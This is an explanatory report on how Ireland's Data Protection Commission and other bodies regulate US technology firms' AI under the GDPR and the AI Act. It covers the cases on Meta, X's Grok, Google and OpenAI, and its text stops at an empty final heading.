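# Ireland as lead EU regulator of US technology firms' AI

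## Why Ireland supervises US technology firms, and how the lead role works

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. Many US technology companies run their European business from Dublin, so the DPC acts as their lead regulator for the whole EU. Its remit includes their use of personal data to train and run AI models.

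Two other EU laws apply to the same firms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and the AI Act covers AI systems and the models they are built on. Only the GDPR gives Ireland the lead through the one-stop-shop, the rule that one national authority leads on a company's use of data across borders, in cooperation with the others. Under the DSA and the AI Act, the European Commission handles much of the supervision of the largest firms itself.

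### The companies in Dublin

In data protection law, the "controller" is the legal entity that decides why and how a company uses personal data and is responsible for that use. Google moved that role to Ireland in 2019. It told users in *Some changes to our service model in Europe* that Google Ireland Limited would become the controller for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland from 22 January that year. Meta (2023) names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as controller for its virtual reality products, and Meta names the same company in its privacy policy for Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) identifies X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company, which had Twitter in its name until April 2025, as the controller for X's EU users. Microsoft lists Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited as a contact in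 its privacy statement, and the DPC decided two complaints against that company in 2025.

The AI laboratories came later. OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office*, and made its Irish subsidiary the data controller for European users in February 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the controller for users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in its *Privacy Policy*.

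Outside observers usually give tax as the main reason companies choose Dublin. heise online's *Ireland* gives this reason for Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok. CPO Magazine agrees about tax but adds that the DPC had by then gained a reputation for lenient penalties and slow investigations. The companies do not give these reasons on their own pages. Another attraction for a newcomer like OpenAI is that a company with a lead authority deals mainly with one regulator instead of one in every member state.

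### When the lead role applies

Under the GDPR, a company's lead supervisory authority is the data protection authority of the country where it has its "main establishment". The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* describes this as typically the place of central administration, or the place in the EU where the company takes its key decisions about data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the EU's data protection authorities sit, narrowed the test in its Opinion 04/2024. A European headquarters counts only if it decides why and how the company uses the data and has the power to put those decisions into effect. If the company makes those decisions outside the EU, it has no main establishment and no lead authority, even if its privacy policy gives a Dublin address.

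On 21 January 2019 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million for how it obtained Android users' consent to personalised advertising. The CNIL reasoned that Google's Dublin office did not then decide how the company used the data, so there was no lead authority and France was free to act. Google Ireland took over as controller the next day.

Any company without a deciding office in the EU is in the same position. The GDPR still covers it if it offers services to people there, and it must appoint a representative. But a representative does not count as an establishment, so each national authority can act on its own territory. Italy's regulator was therefore able to block ChatGPT in March 2023, the year before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over. It is reasonable to question whether such a subsidiary really decides how a San Francisco laboratory trains its models. Experts raised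 the issue of US influence at the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*.

### From complaint to fine

A case begins with a complaint or on the DPC's own initiative. People can complain directly to the DPC or to their own national authority, which forwards the complaint to the DPC. About two-thirds of the cross-border complaints on which the DPC has led since 2018 came through other national authorities. The formal investigation is called an "inquiry" under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, and it can end in orders and fines. The DPC also does a lot of "supervision", in which it talks with a company about a product, often before launch, without making a finding of a breach.

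At the end of a cross-border inquiry, the DPC sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to lodge a "relevant and reasoned objection". The regulators settle many disagreements at this stage. In 2025, for instance, one authority objected to the DPC's draft decision on Microsoft, which had deleted a user's OneDrive files after the user asked for a copy. The two regulators worked out a revised draft, and all the authorities concerned accepted it.

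If the DPC rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB. The board has one month, or two in a complex case, to decide by a two-thirds majority. After that, a simple majority is enough. The board's ruling binds the DPC, which then has a month to adopt a final decision in line with it.

In December 2022 the board told the DPC to carry out new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive categories of data, which the DPC had not covered in its drafts. The DPC sued the board in the EU's General Court, arguing that the board could rule on a draft but could not order new investigations. In January 2025 the court dismissed the case and ordered the DPC to pay costs. It held that an objection to a draft may concern the scope of the investigation. The other authorities can therefore, through the board, make Ireland examine questions it had left out,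 which is a larger power than a say over the size of a fine.

After the final decision, the company can appeal to the Irish courts, and if the board has ruled, it can also ask the EU courts to annul that ruling. Some companies go to court before the final decision. In 2018 a user asked Meta for personal data that its download tools did not provide, and Meta refused. The DPC issued a preliminary draft decision on the case in October 2025, and Meta went to court to challenge it in December.

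Under Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority other than the lead can impose temporary measures in its own country for up to three months, without waiting for the lead authority, if it sees an urgent need to protect people. It can then ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the board takes by simple majority within two weeks. The GDPR presumes urgency if an authority leaves another's formal request for assistance unanswered for a month (the DPC received 1,015 such requests in 2025). Norway used the procedure against Meta in July 2023, when it temporarily banned advertising based on tracking people's behaviour on Facebook and Instagram. That October, the board ordered the DPC to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

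### The legal ground for training AI

The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. Consent is the most familiar, but it is hard to obtain for text collected from the open web, since the people named in it may have no account with the company and may not know it has their data. AI developers have instead used "legitimate interests", which does not require consent. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cites this ground for training models on public web content, data from partners, and users' conversations if they have left training switched on.

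A company has to pass three tests to use this ground:

- The interest must be legitimate: lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. A commercial interest can qualify, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed members' details to sponsors for payment.
- The use of the data must be necessary for that interest. A company fails here if it could reasonably achieve the same thing with less personal data, or none.
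- The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. What they could reasonably have expected matters, as do the sensitivity of the data, the presence of children, and whatever the company has done to reduce the harm.

People also have a right to object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

The third test leaves the most room for disagreement. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2010 did not expect them to train a chatbot. A regulator may think that a clear notice, an easy opt-out and some filtering of the data make up for that, or that only consent would. Both positions start from the same text, and under the one-stop-shop the lead authority is the first to decide between them.

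### The dispute over Irish enforcement

The longest-running complaint about the DPC is that it is slow. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, calculated in *Europe's Enforcement Paralysis* (2021) that 98 per cent of major GDPR cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. That year the European Parliament called for legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. Noyb, the Vienna campaign group co-founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram in May 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect. The DPC did not decide them until 31 December 2022.

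Recent cases have not been faster. Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a €403 million fine on Google in September for its handling of location data, in an inquiry that had opened in February 2020. The case covered conduct up to that month, and Google had already changed several of its practices by the time of the fine, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). An inquiry into the narrow question of whether Tinder's download tool gave users full copies of their data took nearly seven years, from January 2020 to November 2026, and ended in a fine of €11 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million*. AI companies replace their models several times a year, so an inquiry this long could end well after the model it examined had been replaced.

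By the end of 2025, the DPC had concluded 79 per cent of the valid cross-border complaints on which it leads. Most of these end in a settlement with the person who complained. Of the 208 it concluded in 2025, 163 were amicable resolutions and six were decisions. It received 315 new complaints that year, so the backlog grew. It also still had 53 cross-border inquiries open.

Critics also say that the DPC is too lenient when it does decide, and the EDPB's rulings are the best evidence for this. At least seven of the DPC's cases have gone to the board for a binding decision. In three of them, the other authorities pushed the fines far above what Ireland had proposed. The proposed fines below come from the board's published decisions, and the final amounts come from the DPC's *Fines* list.

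| Case | DPC's proposed fine | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, legal ground for advertising (2022) | €46–59 million together | €390 million |
| Facebook, data transfers to the US (2023) | none | €1.2 billion |

In the advertising case, the board also overruled the DPC on a legal question. The DPC's draft decision had accepted that Meta could base personalised advertising on its contract with users, but the final decision found that it could not.

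The DPC cites the €4.04 billion in fines it imposed between May 2018 and the end of 2025, including €530.77 million in 2025. It imposed at least €1.7 billion of that total because other authorities insisted on it, as the table above shows. Of the 2025 amount, €530 million was a single fine on TikTok, a Chinese-owned company, and the rest fell on Irish public bodies. The DPC fined no US technology firms that year, but it reprimanded Patreon, Yahoo and Microsoft.

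Staff and funding are part of the DPC's response. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025, up from 27 in 2014, and a budget of €29.12 million. New cases rose by 45 per cent in 2025, while funding rose by about €1 million.

The government filled the third of three commissioner posts with Niamh Sweeney, who began a five-year term in October 2025. She had been head of public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, and later worked for the payments company Stripe. More than 40 civil society groups wrote to the EU's justice commissioner to express "extreme concern", PYMNTS (2025) reported. The ICCL then filed a formal complaint with the European Commission, arguing that the selection process lacked safeguards for independence. The interview panel had included a lawyer who used to work for technology companies, and a rival candidate complained about this, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former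 tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*. Ireland's Department of Justice said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, and a European Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission had no power to act on it.

Sweeney replies that some scrutiny is appropriate and that regulators benefit from people who know the industry. Bracy (2026), in *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*, reports that she agreed with her two colleagues to stay out of decisions on Meta and Stripe and related matters from her time there, which was 2015 to 2021 for Meta. If those dates limit the whole undertaking, it does not cover Meta's use of Europeans' posts to train AI, which began after she left, but her wording can also be read more broadly. She took part in the Google decision, so her arrival has not stopped large fines on US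 firms.

Sweeney blames delays on litigation and the close attention Irish courts pay to fair procedure. Of 15 large inquiries the DPC has completed, 13 are in court. Companies do fight hard over procedure. In May 2025, for example, the DPC had to go to the Court of Appeal to stop Meta from putting an appeal on hold until an EU case had finished. Such litigation explains why cases take years to end after a decision, but it explains much less of the six years Google and Tinder waited for a decision.

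Most of the fines are unpaid because, under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the total levied by September 2026 at about €4.5 billion and the amount paid at barely €20 million, less than 0.5 per cent. The DPC's April list shows that €17 million of that came from a 2022 fine on Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. Most of the rest came from banks, public bodies and other domestic organisations. Eleven fines on technology companies, worth just over €4 billion, were under appeal.

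Sweeney argues that orders to change a product are more effective than fines. Her example is that Instagram and TikTok had to make accounts private by default for users under 18. Her point is reasonable and may be especially important for AI, since an order can change how a company uses data while a contested fine is still in court. But an order at the end of an inquiry comes no sooner than a fine.

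Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027, sets deadlines and common procedures for cross-border GDPR cases. Investigations will normally have to finish within 15 months, or 12 for simpler cases, with an extension of up to 12 months for the most complex. The lead authority will also have to share an early summary of the key issues with the other authorities, so that they argue about scope before the draft decision rather than after it. Under the 27-month maximum, the Google inquiry would have ended by mid-2022. The regulation does not change how Irish courts confirm fines or hear appeals.

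## How the Data Protection Commission has handled AI training and chatbots

The DPC has handled AI mainly through supervision, meaning talks with companies about their products. In 2024 it also took X to court over how X trained its Grok models, and it has opened formal inquiries into AI training at X and Google. By early December 2026 it had published no decision in either inquiry. Its views on AI training therefore appear mostly in recommendations and press statements, which lack the legal force of a decision.

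### Supervision before launch

A supervision case often starts when a company tells the DPC about a product it plans to release in the EU. The company hands over its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data and which sets out the risks to people and how the company will reduce them. DPC staff question the company, sometimes ask for a demonstration, and send recommendations. They may also require a follow-up report some months after launch. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), companies take part voluntarily, and the DPC aims to influence a product's design before the product uses anyone's data. The DPC often starts these talks itself, and it made the first approach in 200 of its 352 engagements with technology companies in 2025.

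The Data Protection Commission (DPC) engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including products from Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Most of these engagements led to recommendations. Linkomies reported from a Dublin conference in May 2026 that AI now makes up a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and that generative AI makes up 79 per cent of that quarter (*Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

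Transparency is the most prominent issue. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, wrote that 72 per cent of "decisions" by the DPC's supervision staff involved it. That wording is misleading, because supervision does not produce decisions in the legal sense. The DPC's own charts count the issues it cited in its recommendations on AI, so the figure most likely means that 72 per cent of those recommendations raised transparency. It does not measure proven breaches. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as to keep fraudsters from learning how to evade a detection system. The DPC told companies that explaining a use of data afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand.

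In March 2025, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that from early November it would train its own generative AI models on data from its members in the EU. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and the period it would draw them from. It also explained the opt-out more clearly, strengthened its measures to exclude data from under-18s, and added filters for pages and groups where people share sensitive information, such as trade union content. The DPC wrote that it had not approved LinkedIn's training or found it compliant, but that it saw no need to intervene further for the time being.

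Five months before LinkedIn came forward, the DPC had fined it €310 million over targeted advertising. The DPC found that LinkedIn could not rely on legitimate interests to analyse members' behaviour and target advertising at them. LinkedIn has appealed that decision. It relies on the same legal ground for AI training, and the DPC has not ruled on whether it can.

### Meta's training on public posts

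In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. The DPC raised concerns, but Meta began notifying users and gave them until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed people's consent and asking the authorities to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. On 14 June the DPC announced that Meta had paused the plan at the DPC's request.

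The pause lasted almost a year. In September 2024 the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models, which the board issued in December. Meta sent revised documents in February 2025. In March it launched its Meta AI chatbot in Europe, and the DPC said it would keep the product under review, RTÉ reported. After hearing from the other European authorities, the DPC made further recommendations on the training. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta made, among them:

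- notifications to all users in both 2024 and 2025, with a longer period in which to respond;
- a simpler objection form that works inside the apps and in every European country;
- information on how to switch all of one's published posts from public to private;
- removal of identifying details from the training data, and filters on both the data and the model's output.

Meta did not have to ask for consent, and it still trains on adults' public posts unless they object. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that users can object without giving a reason, but that the opt-out covers only what they published themselves, not other people's posts in which they appear. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that an objection affects only future training, because nobody can currently remove the influence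 of data from a model already trained on it.

Other authorities were more openly wary than the DPC. Euronews (2025) reported that those in Belgium, the Netherlands and Hamburg warned users about Meta's plan in April 2025. On 14 May, noyb formally demanded that Meta stop and threatened to seek an EU-wide injunction. It noted that the EU's Court of Justice had refused in 2023 to let Meta rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, and argued that the case for AI training was no stronger.

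On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an urgent injunction. After a summary review, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its model and no equally effective but less intrusive way to do so. It also found that the notices, the right to object and the restriction to public posts sufficiently protected users. The court noted that its view matched that of the DPC, which had taken no action against the plan. This gave the DPC's position more weight than the DPC itself had claimed, since it says it has neither approved Meta's training nor found it compliant. Hamburg's commissioner then dropped an urgency procedure to stop the training in Germany.

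Meta started training on 27 May 2025. The DPC had required it to report on how well the safeguards work and expected the report that October. In its annual report, published in June 2026, the DPC wrote instead that Meta's report is due once the company has completed a training run with European data. Meta had met a similar requirement on another product more quickly. It began using facial recognition in the EU to find scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces, and gave the DPC a report five months later, in August 2025. The DPC shared that report with the other authorities.

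### The European opinion on AI models

The DPC asked the EDPB when an AI model counts as anonymous, when a company can rely on legitimate interests to develop and use one, and what the consequences are if a company trained the model unlawfully. The board answered in Opinion 28/2024.

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so it does not apply to an anonymous model itself, although it still applies to any personal data that people type into the model or that a company collects through it. In July 2024 the Hamburg authority had argued that large language models do not store personal data. The board did not accept this as a general rule. It held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract training data about individuals from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. The assessment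 must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A developer needs evidence, such as records of how it selected and filtered the training data and tests of whether attackers can make the model reproduce that data.

The board confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests as a ground for AI if they pass the usual three tests. It gave a chatbot that assists users as an example of an interest that could qualify. In the balancing test, whether a person could have expected a company to train a model on their post depends not only on whether the post was public, but also on the setting in which they shared it, their relationship with the company and what the company told them.

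A company can improve its position by reducing the harm. The board suggested replacing names and other identifiers, announcing the training some time before it starts, and offering an unconditional right to object beforehand. For data collected from the web, it suggested leaving out sensitive sources and sites that refuse automated collection. Meta's longer notice period and its objection form, which requires no reason, closely match this advice.

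The effect of unlawful training depends on what happens to the model afterwards:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the original breach may make the later use unlawful too. The authority has to judge this in each case.
- If another company uses such a model, it should check how the developer trained it, including whether a regulator or court has found a breach. A company that skips this check may be in breach itself.
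- If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the original breach does not make later use unlawful. The developer can still face a penalty for the training.

Regulators can order a company to delete unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself. This gives them more power over a developer than a fine would, but the DPC has not used that power against an AI model.

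The board set no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" risk and did not judge any company's model. It also left out the rules on special category data, such as information about health, religion or political views, although public posts often contain such data. The DPC described the result as general criteria, so each lead authority decides how to apply them to the companies it supervises. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR on AI training. Schrems said people's data would become "fair game" for AI companies, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

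### The court action and inquiry on Grok

X was less cooperative than Meta. In 2024 the DPC asked it to stop using Europeans' posts to train Grok, or at least to delay the next version of the model, which X planned to launch that August. X refused both, according to the DPC's case as reported in Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*.

The DPC then applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an order suspending, restricting or banning a use of data before completing an inquiry if it sees an urgent need to protect people. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) records that on 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of European users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made the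 commitment permanent and the court struck out the case. The Data Protection Commission (2024) noted that it had never used this power before as lead authority.

The action secured an undertaking within a month, after ordinary requests had failed. But the undertaking covered only posts that X had processed over less than three months, and the court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. Complaints about the training were still pending. Bloomberg (2024) reported that DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland said the EDPB's opinion, which the DPC requested at the same time, would help the regulator deal with these complaints.

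On 11 April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced an inquiry into X's Irish company over the use of Europeans' publicly accessible posts to train the Grok models, which Elon Musk's company xAI develops. The DPC is examining whether X had a legal ground for this and whether it told users clearly enough. It is also examining purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. This could be difficult for X, since many people wrote their posts years before Grok existed.

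X answered several rounds of questions in 2025, and the DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year. In February 2026 the DPC opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images that people had made with Grok.

### Google's PaLM 2

The DPC announced its inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 model on 12 September 2024. The inquiry is narrower than the X case and covers whether Google had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it used Europeans' personal data to develop the model, and whether it did. A finding against Google would not by itself mean that the training lacked a legal basis.

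Google began replacing PaLM 2 with its Gemini models in December 2023, nine months before the inquiry opened. A decision could still clarify when developers must assess the risks of training, but it would come too late to change how Google built PaLM 2.

### OpenAI and ChatGPT

When OpenAI's Irish company became the controller for European users in February 2024, the DPC became the lead authority for ChatGPT. Italy had blocked the service in March 2023 and let it return a month later, after OpenAI added an age check, more information and a way to object to training.

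The Italian authority continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal ground, had not properly informed people, and had lacked adequate age checks. The authority could still rule on this conduct because the conduct dated from before the Irish company took over. It sent the file to the DPC so that the DPC could investigate any breaches that had continued. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

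The DPC announced no inquiry into OpenAI in 2025. Its published work on ChatGPT that year concerns ChatGPT Agent, a feature that can carry out tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant. OpenAI told the DPC about the feature in February. DPC staff reviewed the impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the safeguards, then recommended improvements. OpenAI launched the feature in the EU that July with a revised help page and new notices, including a reminder that users should watch what the agent does. The changes the DPC describes all concern what users are told, not what the agent can do or how OpenAI trained its underlying model.

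### AI agents and private messages

By late 2026 the DPC had a more serious concern about agents. When a user connects one to an email or messaging account, it can read messages from people who have never agreed to this and probably do not know about it. Several companies had also planned to train their models on data from these private messages.

In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the Data Protection Commission (DPC) says that training AI on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR". On 4 December 2026 it announced that companies it did not name had committed not to do so. Several companies also promised not to train on special category data, but talks on that continue.

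This is the best evidence so far for early engagement. The DPC obtained the commitments after a few weeks of talks. By then, its inquiry into X had run for almost 20 months and its inquiry into Google for almost 27. Acting early is especially valuable with AI training, because a later order may not be able to remove the data from a model. Early engagement also lets the DPC deal with products that it would never have the staff to investigate formally.

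But the public cannot check most of what the DPC achieves this way. Users do not know whether the company that runs their agent is among those that made the commitments, and the DPC has not published the terms. Other European authorities also have less say than in an inquiry. They can comment on a company's plans, as they did with Meta's, but without a draft decision they cannot lodge a formal objection and have the EDPB overrule Ireland.

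Engagement also depends on companies believing that the DPC will act if they refuse. X gave way only after the DPC went to court. The DPC says it will take further action on private messages where necessary. However, the DPC has never set out its reading of the law in a decision on AI training, and a company that disputes that reading could point this out.

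## Who enforces the AI Act and online safety law, with the Grok images as an example

The AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they use personal data, and the DPC is one of 15 public bodies with a role in enforcing it in Ireland. The European Commission supervises the best-known AI products of the US firms in Dublin and also takes the lead on the largest platforms under the DSA.

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. It sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to select staff. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Regulators have been able to enforce the bans and most of the transparency rules since 2 August 2026, according to Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Much of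 the Irish authorities' work has not started because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety law.

### Ireland's 15 authorities

Every member state needs at least one "market surveillance authority", which checks AI systems against the AI Act and can penalise breaches. In March 2025 the Irish government decided to use existing regulators and named eight public bodies. Regulations that July gave the role to nine, and the government agreed that month to add five more.

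*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Irish parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026), lists 15 authorities. They include the Central Bank, the medical devices regulator, the railway regulator and the Workplace Relations Commission, as well as the DPC and Coimisiún na Meán, the media and online safety regulator. The Minister for Transport is on the list because the 2025 regulations give the minister a different job, approving and supervising the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems before they go on sale.

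The DPC has a narrower role under the AI Act than under the GDPR. The 2025 regulations designated it under Article 74(8) of the Act, which concerns high-risk AI in areas such as policing, border control and the courts. Most users of these systems are public bodies. The DPC's authority over how US companies train and run chatbots still comes from the GDPR.

### The AI Office of Ireland

The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 gives the authorities their powers under Irish law and sets up the AI Office of Ireland to coordinate them. The government published the Bill in June and the president signed it on 21 July. Parliament made no amendments, which the law firm Matheson calls "somewhat unusual" in *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The parliamentary committee that had held hearings on an earlier outline of the Bill had not yet published its report when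 the Dáil was about to debate the Bill.

The Office was established on 31 July. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, was previously responsible for education, innovation and AI at the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The government named a chairwoman and board a few days later (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). The board has seven members. The enterprise minister chose the first members directly but must choose later ones from candidates recommended by the state's recruitment service.

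The Office helps the authorities share information, investigate jointly and find technical and legal expertise. It is Ireland's contact point for the European Commission and the public, and it keeps a register of banned practices and serious incidents. It also promotes AI innovation. It supervises no sector itself, so a company under investigation will deal with one of the other authorities.

The Office is independent by law, but the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) allows the minister to direct it in writing to follow government policy on AI. The power does not cover the Office's coordination of the authorities, its support for joint investigations, its provision of expertise, or the procedure for fines, so it applies mainly to the Office's work on promotion, public awareness and advice. These limits protect individual cases from ministerial orders, although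 the Office must still "have regard to" government policy in everything it does.

### How an authority investigates and fines

An authority's officers can enter business premises, seize material and obtain AI products under a cover identity. They can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, in some circumstances, its source code.

If officers reasonably suspect a breach of certain high-risk or transparency rules, they can serve a "contravention notice" that orders the company to fix the problem or withdraw the product. The company has 14 working days to appeal to the District Court, and the notice does not take effect during that time. For a banned practice, or a product that puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, officers can serve a "prohibition notice". This can take effect as soon as the company receives it, and an appeal does not suspend it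 unless the court agrees. Ignoring either notice without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offence.

A prohibition notice could therefore stop a product within days. Under data protection law, the DPC has to ask the High Court for an urgent suspension, as it did over X's training of Grok in 2024.

Fines take longer. Most of the authorities follow these steps:

1. An officer sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance, with the grounds and the evidence, and considers its reply.
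2. If the officer still suspects a breach and the authority consents, the officer refers the case to the AI Office, which assigns an independent adjudicator.
3. The adjudicator gives the company at least 30 days for written submissions, and can hold a hearing if these do not settle a dispute about the facts.
4. The adjudicator decides on the balance of probabilities whether the company broke the law, and sets any fine.
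5. The authority has 14 working days to adopt the finding or drop the case.
6. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not, the authority must ask the court to confirm the finding.

The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission use their own procedures instead.

As with a GDPR fine, the company owes nothing until a court confirms the fine. Under this procedure, that court is always the High Court. If the company has not appealed, the court must normally confirm the fine unless it finds a fundamental error of law or considers the fine clearly excessive. A company that loses an appeal in the High Court can appeal further only with that court's permission, on a point of law of exceptional public importance. This could shorten the kind of litigation that has left most of the DPC's fines unpaid. But an adjudicator can refer a disputed point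 of law to the High Court during a case and must then wait for the answer, which gives companies an early chance to argue for delay.

### Gaps in the Irish law

The AI Act requires each country's contact point to be a market surveillance authority. The government's February 2026 outline would have given the AI Office that status, but the published Bill made the Office the contact point without it. *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026), an analysis by the Dublin law firm William Fry, warned that Ireland would breach Article 70(2) unless the Office was designated a market surveillance authority.

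Matheson understood that the government intended to correct this with separate regulations. The government has since made regulations designating "further bodies" as market surveillance authorities, but the summary in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) does not name them, so it does not show whether the Office is included. Designation matters for Ireland's compliance with EU law, but would not by itself give the Office a sector to supervise.

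Funding could be a more serious problem. The February outline proposed a levy to fund the new work, but the Bill left it out. The state budget funds the AI Office. William Fry expected funding for the other authorities to be one of the main questions in parliament, which then passed the Bill unchanged. The AI Act requires these authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and Ireland now has to provide that expertise across many small and medium-sized regulators.

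The most important gap for US technology firms is in the order that brought the Irish law into force. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) started almost all of it on 31 July, but left out two entries in the list of authorities that can use the adjudication procedure. In the Bill's list, those entries are Coimisiún na Meán and the DPC, the two Irish regulators that deal most with large online platforms. Under the order, neither can refer a case to an adjudicator for an AI Act fine.

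The Data Protection Commission's *FAQs* also describe its powers to supervise and enforce the AI Act as a matter for "forthcoming legislation". The government promised a second Bill for autumn 2026, which would also bring Irish law into line with the Digital Omnibus, but it does not appear to have published the Bill by early December. Parliament still has a year before the first high-risk rules apply, but the bans and most transparency rules already apply.

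### Many regulators or one

The government argues that spreading enforcement across existing regulators lets Ireland draw on their experience. This is convincing for AI in regulated sectors. The medical devices regulator already knows how a faulty device can harm a patient, and the Central Bank already supervises the lenders that use AI to assess borrowers. A new agency would have to learn these sectors, and companies would have to deal with it as well as their usual regulator.

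Spain was the first EU country to set up a dedicated agency for AI supervision, AESIA. It is both a market surveillance authority and the country's contact point, and it supports small companies and start-ups. A central agency can bring scarce technical staff together, apply the law consistently and give the public an obvious place to complain. In Ireland, a company whose AI product affects several sectors may have to deal with several authorities, which will have to agree on which of them leads.

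Even a country with a central agency will probably need to involve other regulators, because the AI Act steers financial AI towards financial regulators and police AI towards data protection authorities. Ireland's approach of using many regulators may work well if the AI Office can supply experts to those that lack them. Without enough money for that, Ireland would have many authorities with strong legal powers but few people able to examine an AI model.

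### What the European Commission supervises

The choice of model matters less for the largest US firms, because much of their AI falls outside Ireland's responsibility. Article 75 of the AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini app all fit this description.

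The EU AI Office is also solely responsible for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, which the DSA defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This includes Meta AI in Instagram and Grok in X. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

National authorities remain responsible for some systems built on a company's own model. These are AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, and systems in certain sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial services.

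Ireland is also responsible for systems that a company builds on another company's model. If a Dublin start-up used an OpenAI model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, an Irish authority would supervise the tool and the Commission would supervise the model. National authorities also supervise systems that use no general-purpose model, such as a conventional credit-scoring program, unless they are part of a very large platform. A head office in Dublin can make Ireland the lead authority for the rest of the EU under the GDPR, but not under the AI Act.

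Irish officers can still help the Commission in joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in two or more countries. They can obtain a warrant and enter a company's premises so that Commission officials can carry out an inspection.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

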